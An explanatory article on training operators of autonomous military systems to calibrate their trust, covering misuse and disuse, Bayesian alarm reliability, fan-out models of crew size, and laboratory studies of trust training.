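# Training operators to trust autonomous military systems, and testing whether the promised crew savings are real

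## What operator trust and manning savings mean

An autonomous military system is a vehicle, weapon or computer program that carries out part of its work without a person directing each step. Armed forces buy such systems to keep soldiers out of danger and act faster, and because they expect to do the same work with fewer people. A person, called the operator, still has to run the system, leaving it alone when it is working well and stepping in when it is not. Armed forces rely on training to teach operators to do both. The two questions are whether such training works and whether the force then really needs fewer people.

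Operator trust and manning savings have both become more pressing in the United States. In December 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on early steps toward a command for drone operations that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before. Such a command would need a staffing plan, and its planners would have to guess how much supervision autonomous machines need.

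### Manual control, supervisory control and full autonomy

Driving a ten-truck supply convoy is an example of a job the US Army is interested in automating. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of trust in military AI, notes that the Army hopes self-driving trucks will let fewer of its people ride on supply runs in combat areas.

Under manual control, a soldier drives each truck and does all the steering and braking. Under supervisory control, soldiers drive the lead truck, and nine trucks with no one aboard follow by themselves. One soldier in the lead cab sets the route and spacing, watches a screen and can halt any of the nine. Under full autonomy, depot staff load the trucks and enter a destination, and nobody watches the trucks or can intervene until they arrive.

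The middle arrangement matters most for training. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defined it strictly. The computer must close a control loop on its own, which here means that it measures the gap to the truck ahead, compares it with the gap the soldier asked for, brakes or accelerates, and measures again. The person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information back. In a repeating cycle, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result to plan better next time. Very little of this work resembles driving, because it comes in bursts and calls more for judgement than for steady manual control. Sheridan and Hennessy also stressed that one supervisor can serve many low-level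 controllers at once, and the hoped-for saving in people comes from this.

The Pentagon draws similar lines for weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. People in the field often describe roughly the same categories as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive contains no blanket rule requiring a human in the loop, although officials often cite one. In 2026 the White House ordered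 the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Real machines don't fit neatly into the categories. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, describes an earlier scheme in which autonomy depends on the person's place in the loop, the machine's complexity, and the function it performs. A truck, for example, may be able to steer itself but unable to choose its route. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, likewise treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They expect the person's role to move from controlling robots toward commanding them, much as an officer states an intent and leaves the method to subordinates.

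Crew size depends on rules of use as much as on engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as a weapon that can fly a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In the field, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. A planner who based the number of operators on the drone's technical capacity would therefore have assigned too few.

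### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "I trust it" can mean that I think well of something, intend to use it, or already use it. Researchers need to distinguish these meanings. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. The vulnerability is easy to overlook. A soldier watching driverless trucks circle a test track risks nothing, so an opinion formed there may change on a mined road. Konaev and colleagues use a narrower military definition, confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned tasks. This definition leaves out what the operator could lose.

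Reliance is behaviour. The soldier in the lead cab relies on the following trucks by letting them drive without checking them. Trustworthiness is how well and dependably the machine itself performs in given conditions.

Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect attitude and behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the system on can all interfere. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it.

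Operators can also rely on a system they don't trust. Suppose a sergeant has seen the following trucks brake late and does not trust them. The ammunition has to arrive by dawn and there are not enough drivers for ten trucks, so the sergeant sends the convoy out in automatic mode. A log would record complete reliance, and it would be a mistake to read that as trust. Small crews make this mistake more likely, because once the drivers are gone the operator may have no other way to do the job.

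Operators can also trust a system more or less than it deserves. Sheridan and Hennessy held that an operator acts on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual merits. Lee and See make a weaker claim, that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and this fits the sergeant better.

### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and it lets the machine's errors go uncaught. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a weapon crew, over-trust can lead to firing on one's own side. US Patriot missile batteries showed this danger in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

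Under-trust is trust that falls short of what the machine can do. Lee and See, who call it distrust, mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Checking is a less visible problem than outright rejection. An operator who doubts the system may spend much more time checking its low-level functions, as Sheridan and Hennessy observed, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task by hand. The labour that the machine was supposed to save is then spent on supervision.

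Those two terms describe attitudes. The standard terms for the matching behaviour, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and they say its effects include poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms.

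A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose the trucks carry an obstacle sensor that catches 99 percent of real obstacles and wrongly flags 1 percent of clear stretches of road, and that one stretch in a thousand has an obstacle on it. Over 100,000 stretches, the convoy meets 100 obstacles and the sensor catches 99 of them, but it also raises 999 alarms on clear road. About ten in every eleven alarms are false, and a crew that has to halt for each one will soon want to turn the sensor off. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

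They also use the term abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how that affects human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. A navy or army would be committing abuse in this sense if it cut a crew before working out what the remaining people could manage.

Automation bias is a more specific failing. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes it as the tendency to favour information from automated systems over other sources. The operator follows the machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence, as when a soldier whose screen shows a clear road does not look out of the window to check.

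### Calibrating trust is a different aim from building it

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the current situation. Lee and See add two other properties of trust that are important for training, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run.

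Suppose the convoy's follower trucks finish 98 of every 100 legs without help on paved road but only 70 in heavy dust, and the convoy meets the two conditions equally often. A soldier who expects 84 successes in 100 everywhere is right on average, but watches the trucks too closely on paved road and not closely enough in dust. A questionnaire that measured only overall trust in the trucks would miss this problem.

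This is why "building trust" and "calibrating trust" are different aims. Building trust means raising it, while calibrating it means matching it to what the machine can do, which for some machines and some conditions means lowering it. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A course that showed recruits only successful runs on good roads would build trust effectively, but it would give them the wrong expectations for operating in dust.

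Defence institutions often talk about building trust. Konaev and colleagues found that US military research focused more on technical features meant to "build trust into the system", such as transparency and reliability, than on the people who do the trusting. They consider such features necessary but not enough. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving US officers, warn at length against excessive trust, but they also write of "building trust" and hope that early training will give operators confidence in AI. The phrase does no harm if operators trust the machine less than it deserves, but someone has to establish that for each machine before writing the course.

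Lee and See recommend teaching operators how reliable the system is likely to be, what governs its behaviour and what its designers intended it for. Training should also cover how the surroundings change its capability. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which people understand well enough to judge when to rely on it. The two can conflict, because high performance sometimes requires algorithms that operators cannot follow. A simpler, less capable system may then give better results when people operate it.

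### Manning, and what counts as a saving

Manning is the number and mix of people a force assigns to run a ship, vehicle, weapon or headquarters. The mix matters because two technicians cannot always replace two drivers. A new system produces a manning saving when it reduces the number of people, or their cost, while output stays the same. An automated convoy that uses half the soldiers but delivers half the supplies does not produce a manning saving.

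Forces count positions in three ways. Required positions are the people whom a workload analysis shows the job needs. Funded positions are those the budget pays for. Assigned positions are those with an actual person in them. The figures usually differ, since budgets fall short of requirements and recruiting falls short of budgets. Here are some invented numbers for a small transport unit before and after it receives self-driving trucks:

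| Way of counting | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Required | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Funded | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Assigned | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Each row is a defensible measure of something different, but comparing figures from different rows is misleading. For example, subtracting the 10 people present afterwards from the 20 positions required before gives a saving of 10, but the requirement fell by only 8. The other 2 positions are vacancies in the new unit, and the 10 people present have to cover that work too.

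Crew savings also depend on which people are counted. Having fewer people on the platform, meaning the truck, ship or aircraft itself, may not reduce the total. Nine trucks without drivers may need remote operators at a base, technicians for the sensors, and a recovery team for stranded vehicles. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for leave or sickness. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that a convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put fewer of them at risk. Reducing that risk is a good reason to buy the trucks, but the size of the army could stay the same.

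Sheridan and Hennessy described how designers should decide on a crew size. Managers or designers propose a number, then analysts break the job into tasks and compare the work with what people can do. If the work is too much for the proposed crew, the number and the design of the controls both have to change, and the analysts start again. Sheridan and Hennessy also wanted designers to use mock-ups and simulation early and to give operators a say.

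Crew savings depend on trust because planners shrink a crew on the assumption that people can safely leave the machine alone for much of the day. Formal models of reliance and crew size express this assumption in equations. If each of the nine trucks needs six minutes of attention an hour, one soldier has 54 minutes of work and can just about manage. If that soldier distrusts the trucks and gives each one ten minutes, the work takes 90 minutes an hour, and the unit needs a second supervisor who wasn't in the plan. If the soldier trusts them too much and gives each one only a minute, the small crew will seem more than sufficient until a truck fails while nobody is watching.

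## Models of when to rely on a machine and how many operators it needs

One simple formula gives the point at which an operator should act on a machine's warning, and another estimates how many machines one operator can handle. The numbers below are invented unless a named study supplies them. With these numbers, misjudging a machine can more than double the crew it needs, or halve the estimate of that crew.

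### When an alert deserves belief

Suppose an air-defence radar picks up 10,000 aircraft, which its operators call tracks, and 1 percent of them are hostile. A program called a classifier labels each track hostile or friendly, and is right for 95 percent of the tracks of each kind. It correctly labels 95 of the 100 hostile tracks, but it also labels 495 of the 9,900 friendly tracks hostile. The operator therefore sees 590 "hostile" labels, of which only 95, or about 16 percent, are correct.

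Many people expect an answer near 95 percent, because they mix up two questions. If a track is hostile, the chance that the classifier calls it hostile is 95 percent. If the classifier has called a track hostile, the chance that it really is hostile is 16 percent. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, converts one figure into the other. Write p for the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), h for the share of hostile tracks that the classifier catches (the hit rate), and f for the share of friendly tracks that it wrongly calls hostile (the false-alarm rate). Then:

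chance that a "hostile" call is right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.01, h = 0.95 and f = 0.05, this comes to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16.

Raising the hit rate hardly helps. A classifier that caught every hostile track would still be right in only 17 percent of its "hostile" calls, because most of the alarms come from the far larger harmless group, as with the convoy's obstacle sensor. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent to make half the calls right, and to about one friendly track in 940 to make nine in ten right.

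The base rate matters for training too. In an exercise with as many hostile tracks as friendly ones, the same classifier's "hostile" calls are right 95 percent of the time. An operator who trains with the classifier there and then monitors a quiet border will believe its "hostile" calls far too readily.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which of these figures to give operators. Sixty participants used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood in for keeping a swarm of drones level. At the same time, they had to spot a person in photographs from the drones. They could see only one display at a time, and each trial lasted ten seconds, so checking the photographs took time away from the joystick task. An imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it detected a threat. The researchers told participants one of three things about it: how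 often it was right overall; how often its alarms and its silences were right (the predictive values); or how often it raised an alarm when there was a threat (the hit rate) and stayed silent when there was none.

Participants who heard the overall figure or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately, and scored higher, than those who heard the hit rate. Du and colleagues had expected the hit rate to produce the worst results, because people have to combine it with the base rate to use it and are bad at doing so. The participants were university students playing for a bonus of a few dollars, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a missile crew. Military training would still face a practical difficulty, because a manufacturer can measure a hit rate in a laboratory and print it in the manual, but an instructor has to work out the predictive value again for each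 place where the unit will serve.

### The threshold for acting

A 16 percent chance that a track is hostile doesn't tell the operator what to do. That also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Call the chance that the track is hostile q, the cost of leaving a hostile track alone M (for a miss), and the cost of acting against a friendly one F (for a false alarm). Acting costs (1 − q) × F on average, and doing nothing costs q × M. Acting is the better choice when q × M is larger than (1 − q) × F, which rearranges to:

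q > F / (F + M)

At 16 percent, the operator should act only if a miss is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

"Acting" on an alarm can mean several things, each with its own threshold. Taking a second look at a friendly aircraft wastes perhaps a minute. If missing a hostile aircraft is 100 times as bad as losing that minute, the threshold for looking is 1/101, or about 1 percent, and the operator should check every alarm. If the commander thinks shooting down a friendly aircraft is exactly as bad as letting a hostile one through, the threshold for firing is 50 percent. The probability that this alarm is correct falls between the two thresholds, so the operator should take a second look but hold fire.

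Du and colleagues apply the same percentages to an airport luggage scanner and conclude that, ignoring the consequences of a missed threat, the officer needs to search only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. The officer can't follow this advice because nobody knows in advance which 16 to search. Whether any given flagged bag is worth the time it takes to open depends on the consequences they ignored.

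If a separate sensor, also right 95 percent of the time, calls the same track hostile, q rises from 16 percent to about 78 percent. This works only if the second opinion is independent of the first. A second program that reads the same radar data may repeat the first one's mistake. An operator with automation bias may also repeat it, by calling the track hostile because it is labeled that way on the screen. In that case q is still 16 percent, even though the log records that the operator and the machine agreed.

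### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

The classifier also gives the operator information when it raises no alarm. Of the 9,410 tracks it does not flag, 5 are hostile, so an unflagged track is not hostile 99.95 percent of the time.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is doing what an alarm calls for, and reliance is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent. Reliance usually has a wider meaning, so "relying on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

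An operator who has learned only that the classifier is "95 percent accurate" will greatly overestimate how often its alarms are right and slightly underestimate how often it is right when it gives no alarm. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the classifier itself, because a broken one that called every track friendly would be right 99 percent of the time and would never catch an enemy.

Any saving in labour comes from relying on the machine when it raises no alarm. Suppose checking a track by hand takes three minutes. Checking all 10,000 tracks takes 500 hours, while checking only the 590 that raised alarms takes about 30. This saves 470 hours but leaves 9,410 tracks unchecked, including 5 hostile ones. By the threshold formula, the saving is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 1,900 times as bad as spending three minutes on a check. It is probably worthwhile if the missed track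 is a stray surveillance drone, but may not be if it is a bomber.

Operators who distrust the machine when it raises no alarm will lose the 470 hours saved, because they will go back to checking for themselves. They may distrust it for a poor reason, such as irritation at false alarms, which are weak evidence of how often it misses something. A course should therefore cover alarms and silences separately, and include some cases where the machine misses something and stays silent. A trainee who practises only on alarms gets no evidence of how reliable the machine is when it is silent, which is when it replaces people.

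### Why smooth training breeds over-trust

Misses and breakdowns are hard to teach because good machines have few of them. If a machine fails in 1 percent of runs, and the failures are independent, an operator has about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) of seeing no failures in 50 runs.

If a machine fails in 1 percent of runs and 30 trainees each do 50 runs, about 18 trainees will see no failures, 9 will see one and 3 will see two or more. The 18 have reason to think that the machine never fails. The 9 have seen it fail in 2 percent of their runs, twice the true rate. No trainee can observe the true rate, because 1 percent of 50 runs is half a failure. All 30 took the same course on the same machine, but chance alone gives them different ideas of how reliable it is.

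More practice helps slowly. If a machine fails 1 percent of the time, a trainee needs about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. Fifty clean runs don't rule out a much worse machine, since one that fails 5 percent of the time will get through a set of 50 runs without a failure about once in 13 sets.

Real failures also tend to cluster in particular conditions, so a course held only on good roads will never show the failures that happen in dust, however long it lasts. Instructors can plant failures to teach trainees what they look like and what to do about them, but this distorts trainees' idea of how often to expect one. Five planted failures in 50 runs make a machine that fails 1 percent of the time seem to fail 10 percent of the time. A trainee who believes the higher rate will check the machine too much, so the instructor also has to tell the class the real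 rate.

### From hours of work to a number of people

Analysts can calculate a unit's required positions from its workload by dividing the weekly hours that all its tasks take by the productive hours one person can give each week. For example, suppose a unit with 20 uncrewed vehicles has 420 hours of repair, loading and planning a week. If each person has 35 productive hours after leave, meals, drill and guard duty, the unit needs 12 people.

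The calculated crew size is only as accurate as the two numbers used to calculate it. A planner who assumes 42 productive hours per person instead of 35 gets a smaller crew, of 10, for the same work. The US Navy has based cost estimates on unverified crew assumptions.

Automation complicates this method because planners can easily see the tasks a machine takes away but may overlook the ones it adds. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, repeat Parasuraman and Riley's point that automation doesn't simply replace operators' work but changes it, often in ways designers don't foresee. Operators who become supervisors still have to keep track of the situation, which can be harder when they no longer do the work themselves. Their manual skills also decay. If each person in the unit of 12 needs three hours a week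 to practise taking over by hand, productive time per person falls from 35 hours to 32, and the same 420 hours of work need 14 people.

Counting hours works well for a job like changing a filter, which takes about as long whoever does it. It works less well for supervision, because the hours depend on how far the soldier trusts the vehicles, as in the ten-truck convoy.

### Fan-out, and how trust sets the size of a crew

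Uncrewed aircraft have often needed several operators each. According to *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, designers have tried to let one operator run several aircraft instead, because the military wants to reduce manning. The standard estimate of how many aircraft one operator can run is called fan-out.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.) Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever compass direction the user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time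 is how long it drives before it stops, and its interaction time is how long the user takes to choose a new direction. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vehicle can run on its own for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can handle 10 vehicles, because those 9 minutes are enough to give nine others a minute each.

Neglect time depends on the setting as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich note that more obstacles shorten it, so a figure from an open test range will be too high for a town. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by making the robot slower, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person can then handle more robots, but each robot gets less done. A sales claim about vehicles per operator therefore means little without the speed and terrain.

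The formula accounts for trust only indirectly, through neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often intervened before the robot got into difficulty, sometimes for good reason, as when they saw it heading into a dead end. Neglect time measured from users' behavior therefore depended on the user as well as the robot. They expected a user who didn't trust the robot to intervene much sooner, but left the size of that effect for others to study.

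The table shows how it could affect the unit with 20 vehicles. The vehicles are identical, each can actually run alone for 9 minutes, and each visit takes 1 minute. The last column assumes that every seat is staffed around the clock, or 168 hours a week. If each person spends 28 hours a week at the console and the rest of the working week on briefings, training, breaks and leave, every seat needs six people.

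| Operator's trust | Minutes each vehicle is left alone | Vehicles per operator | Operators on duty for 20 vehicles | People needed for 24-hour cover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches the vehicles | 9 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Too low | 3 | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| Too high | 19 | 20 (on paper) | 1 | 6 |

The under-trusting operators leave each vehicle alone for only 3 minutes, so each operator can handle 4 vehicles, and the unit needs 5 operators on duty instead of the planned 2. To cover a full week, the unit needs 18 more people than planned. The engineers may have been right about the vehicles, but the planner mistakenly used the machine's neglect time in place of the operator's.

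*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and a team falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, this model predicted fan-out better than the two most common earlier models, both of which overestimated it. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports the same result across three experiments and concludes that more autonomy lets a person handle more vehicles only if the person's habits of attention match it.

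If they are right, training can save labour where better engineering can't. In the table, better vehicles would not reduce the crew if operators kept returning to them every few minutes. Teaching those operators that they can safely leave a vehicle alone for 9 minutes would cut the crew from 30 to 12 without any change to the vehicles.

### The saving that over-trust seems to produce

The bottom row of the table has the smallest crew, but it isn't a manning saving because output falls too. An operator who leaves each vehicle for 19 minutes can handle all 20 alone, so six people can cover the week. The vehicles still need attention after 9 minutes, so in each 20-minute cycle a vehicle works properly by itself for 9 minutes, runs below standard for 10 and spends 1 with the operator. At any moment only about 10 of the 20 are doing acceptable work, and one operator could have got as much from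 10 vehicles.

Rare failures are harder to notice than half a unit's vehicles drifting off course. Suppose each vehicle develops a dangerous fault once in 2,000 hours on average, and the force tests the one-operator arrangement with four vehicles for 100 hours each, or 400 vehicle-hours. There is about an 82 percent chance that no fault occurs during the test, in which case the small crew will have done just as well as a larger one. In service, 20 vehicles running day and night build up 3,360 vehicle-hours a week, enough for one or two such faults. Each fault may go unseen for up to 19 minutes, whereas an operator with well-matched trust would have found it within 9. The saving shows up in the accounts at once, but the resulting accidents come later, and nobody may connect them with the size of the crew.

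Some experimental evidence supports the idea that relying on a machine too much and relying on it too little both have drawbacks. Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, analysed a simulated search of damaged buildings in which pairs of operators supervised 24 robots, looked for 34 victims and marked their positions. The robots planned their own routes, but an operator could take over and drive one. In the 25-minute sessions where operators took over least, they found significantly fewer victims. Where they took over most, they felt more time pressure and found no more victims than operators who took over a moderate amount.

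Gao and colleagues attribute these differences to trust. Many participants said in interviews that they couldn't trust the route planner, which kept sending robots back to places they had already searched. But the researchers inferred trust from the interviews and from behaviour, and didn't measure it directly. People who rarely took over might have found driving the robots by hand difficult.

The researchers then built a computer model in which an operator's trust moves gradually toward the machine's performance as the operator sees it. To reproduce the group that took over least, they set starting trust at 95 percent with a time constant of 90 minutes. If trust changes at a rate proportional to the size of the gap between trust and observed performance, as in most such models, a 25-minute mission closes only about a quarter of the initial gap. The model matched the number of victims found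 to within 2.3 percent. Because the researchers chose the settings to fit those same groups, the match shows that slow-moving trust could explain the results but doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Queues, lapses and simultaneous emergencies

The simple fan-out formula describes an operator who is never late. Vehicles ask for help one after another, at convenient intervals, and the operator always notices. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting:

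fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell give two reasons a vehicle may have to wait for its operator. It may queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, since a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. Or the operator may not have noticed that anything is wrong, which they call a loss of situation awareness. Either overwork or boredom can cause this.

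In the example above, waits averaging 2 minutes would cut fan-out from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. The unit would again need 5 operators for its 20 vehicles, even if the operators trusted the vehicles exactly as much as they should.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each of 12 participants, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervised four highly automated aircraft using one of four versions of a planning aid. Waits caused by lapses of awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queuing. Including these waits in the formula reduced predicted capacity in the busier sessions by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the planning aid.

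The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Although that version removed most of the routine work, unnoticed problems still reduced the predicted capacity by over a third. Another version was meant to spread out the workload by highlighting upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes. Operators who had it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

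Each of the four versions had only three users, and none of the 12 participants had flown real uncrewed aircraft on operations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks and describe even the corrected formula as an upper limit. The direction of the error is better supported, because Perkins and colleagues also found that earlier fan-out models gave estimates that were too high.

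An operator with 10 vehicles that each need 1 minute of attention in every 10 is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A planner who kept to that limit would assign 7 vehicles to each operator. Twenty vehicles would then need 3 operators on duty, and staffing those positions for the week would take 18 people.

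The other correction is for emergencies that affect many vehicles at once. Averages work tolerably well when vehicles run into trouble independently, but enemy jamming, a sandstorm or a faulty software update can hit all of them together. If 10 vehicles get lost at the same moment and one operator needs a minute to sort out each, the last one waits 9 minutes for help. An operator who can keep up on an ordinary day may respond far too late in such an emergency, and a force that staffs for the average has in effect accepted that risk.

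Letting an operator give a single order to a whole group of vehicles raises the limit on how many they can control. Perkins found that teams need this kind of control to reach large numbers, but that the operator sees less of what any one vehicle is doing and has less power to direct it. The operator is therefore presumably less likely to catch a vehicle that has gone wrong.

### Is trust the right thing to aim at?

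All of these models assume there is a correct amount of trust, and that operators do better as they approach it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this is true only of what decision theory calls "small-world" problems. In these, people can list the possible states of affairs and the results of each choice, and they know the probabilities or could find them out. In "large-world" problems they can't, and may not even be sure what they are trying to achieve.

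In one example, a hiker in fog asks an AI system which of two paths to take. The system correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter. A storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the system's accuracy perfectly, but this didn't help because distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting, turning back or calling someone with more experience might have been better, but measuring trust in the recommendation would not show that.

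A convoy commander can face both small-world and large-world problems in one morning. Predicting whether the follower trucks will keep their spacing on gravel is a small-world problem, and a few hundred test runs will give a decent answer. Deciding whether to take that road when the enemy may have changed tactics overnight is a large-world problem. A route-planning program may report high confidence in its answer, but the commander has no record of past successes to help judge how far to trust it.

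Benk and Sokol also object that calibration needs a stable reference point, and the classifier example supports their objection. When 1 percent of tracks are hostile, a "hostile" call is right 16 percent of the time. If the share rose to 20 percent on the first night of a war, the same call from the same machine would be right 83 percent of the time. An operator whose trust was perfectly calibrated before the war would then trust the machine far too little, and nobody would know the new base rate until afterwards.

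Researchers who favour calibration reply that it should be defined more carefully. Benk and Sokol discuss a 2024 framework in which Ziyang Guo and colleagues judge reliance against the best decision an ideal reasoner could make with the same information. Jessica Hullman and colleagues add in a 2025 paper that many experiments on AI advice never fully specify the decision problem, so their results can't show whether participants relied on the advice too much or too little. Both groups want researchers to state the probabilities and costs, much as the threshold formula requires. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only after somebody has defined the problem, and that defining it is often the hard part.

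Lee and See gave an older reply in their 2004 review, arguing that trust guides people precisely when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, to understand fully. On that view, people will go on trusting or distrusting machines in large-world problems whatever theorists recommend, so training can't ignore trust. This is a good reason to study trust in such cases, but it doesn't provide the missing standard for how much trust would be right.

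*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) also supports calibration, by showing that the level of trust can be misleading. In a computer simulation of mixed teams, the scenario with the highest trust (73.2) had an unreliable robot and the lowest rate of task success (33.4 percent). The scenario with the lowest trust (38.2) had the highest productivity. Kalluri concludes that the thing to monitor is the gap between trust and capability. No people took part, and the simulated humans trusted according to programmed rules, so the result shows that high trust can accompany poor performance but not how often it does. It still weakens the case for reporting rising trust as a success.

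Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, objects to treating trust as a single quantity. Wood draws on psychological research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. The two can conflict in a weapon. One that holds back when civilians are near will strike less reliably than one that doesn't, and may deserve more trust for that reason. Wood adds that peacekeepers could find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy while a regular unit in a major war trusted the same drone completely.

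The threshold formula can account for part of this. Peacekeepers give much more weight to the harm of a wrongful strike, so they need much stronger evidence before they act, and their lower willingness to rely on the drone is correct for their mission. The formula can't account for the rest, because someone has to decide how much weight to give a civilian death, and no operator can learn that from the machine's track record.

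Wood would like people who use autonomous systems to think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs. A handler learns the animal's abilities and quirks through long work together and is responsible for what it does. This model has much to recommend it for training, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope for large crew savings, because a dog handler usually works with one dog, while an operator with 10 or 20 vehicles has about a minute at a time for each.

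Planners can avoid some of this dispute when they only need to set a crew size. The fan-out formula uses the number of minutes operators actually leave a vehicle alone, and has no term for attitude. Planners can time those minutes with a stopwatch, whether the operators are trusting, wary or tired.

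## Laboratory experiments on training for calibrated trust

When measurements show that operators leave a vehicle alone for too long or too short a time, instructors need a way to correct this. Researchers have tried telling trainees how reliable the machine is, letting them see it fail, teaching them to check its output, training them to communicate with it, and showing them afterwards whether they were right to rely on it. Most participants were university students using desktop simulators. Several techniques changed how much people trusted or checked the machine, but fewer improved their performance on the task.

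### Telling trainees how reliable the machine is

The simplest technique is to tell trainees how often the machine fails and in what conditions. This gives them a realistic expectation from the start, which practice alone might never do. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, call this kind of preparation "trust priming", which includes explaining how a robot makes its decisions and where it may go wrong. They leave open whether it works best hours, days or weeks before a mission. They also expect a better understanding of the robot to raise trust in it, which would be the wrong result if the robot is worse than the trainees had supposed.

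*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on research for the US Air Force, describes a test with 161 students. Each student supervised four simulated drones that flew to their targets unaided. A recognition program labelled the vehicle in each drone's photograph "enemy" or "friendly", and the student could accept the label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, the labels from all four drones were always right. For the others, one drone's labels were right only 70 percent of the time and the other three drones' labels were always right. Within each group, some students were told every drone's accuracy beforehand and, after each answer, whether they had been right. The rest were told neither.

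Students who had one bad drone and no help trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Shaw calls this system-wide trust, because one bad drone lowers trust in the good ones. In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust lacked specificity.

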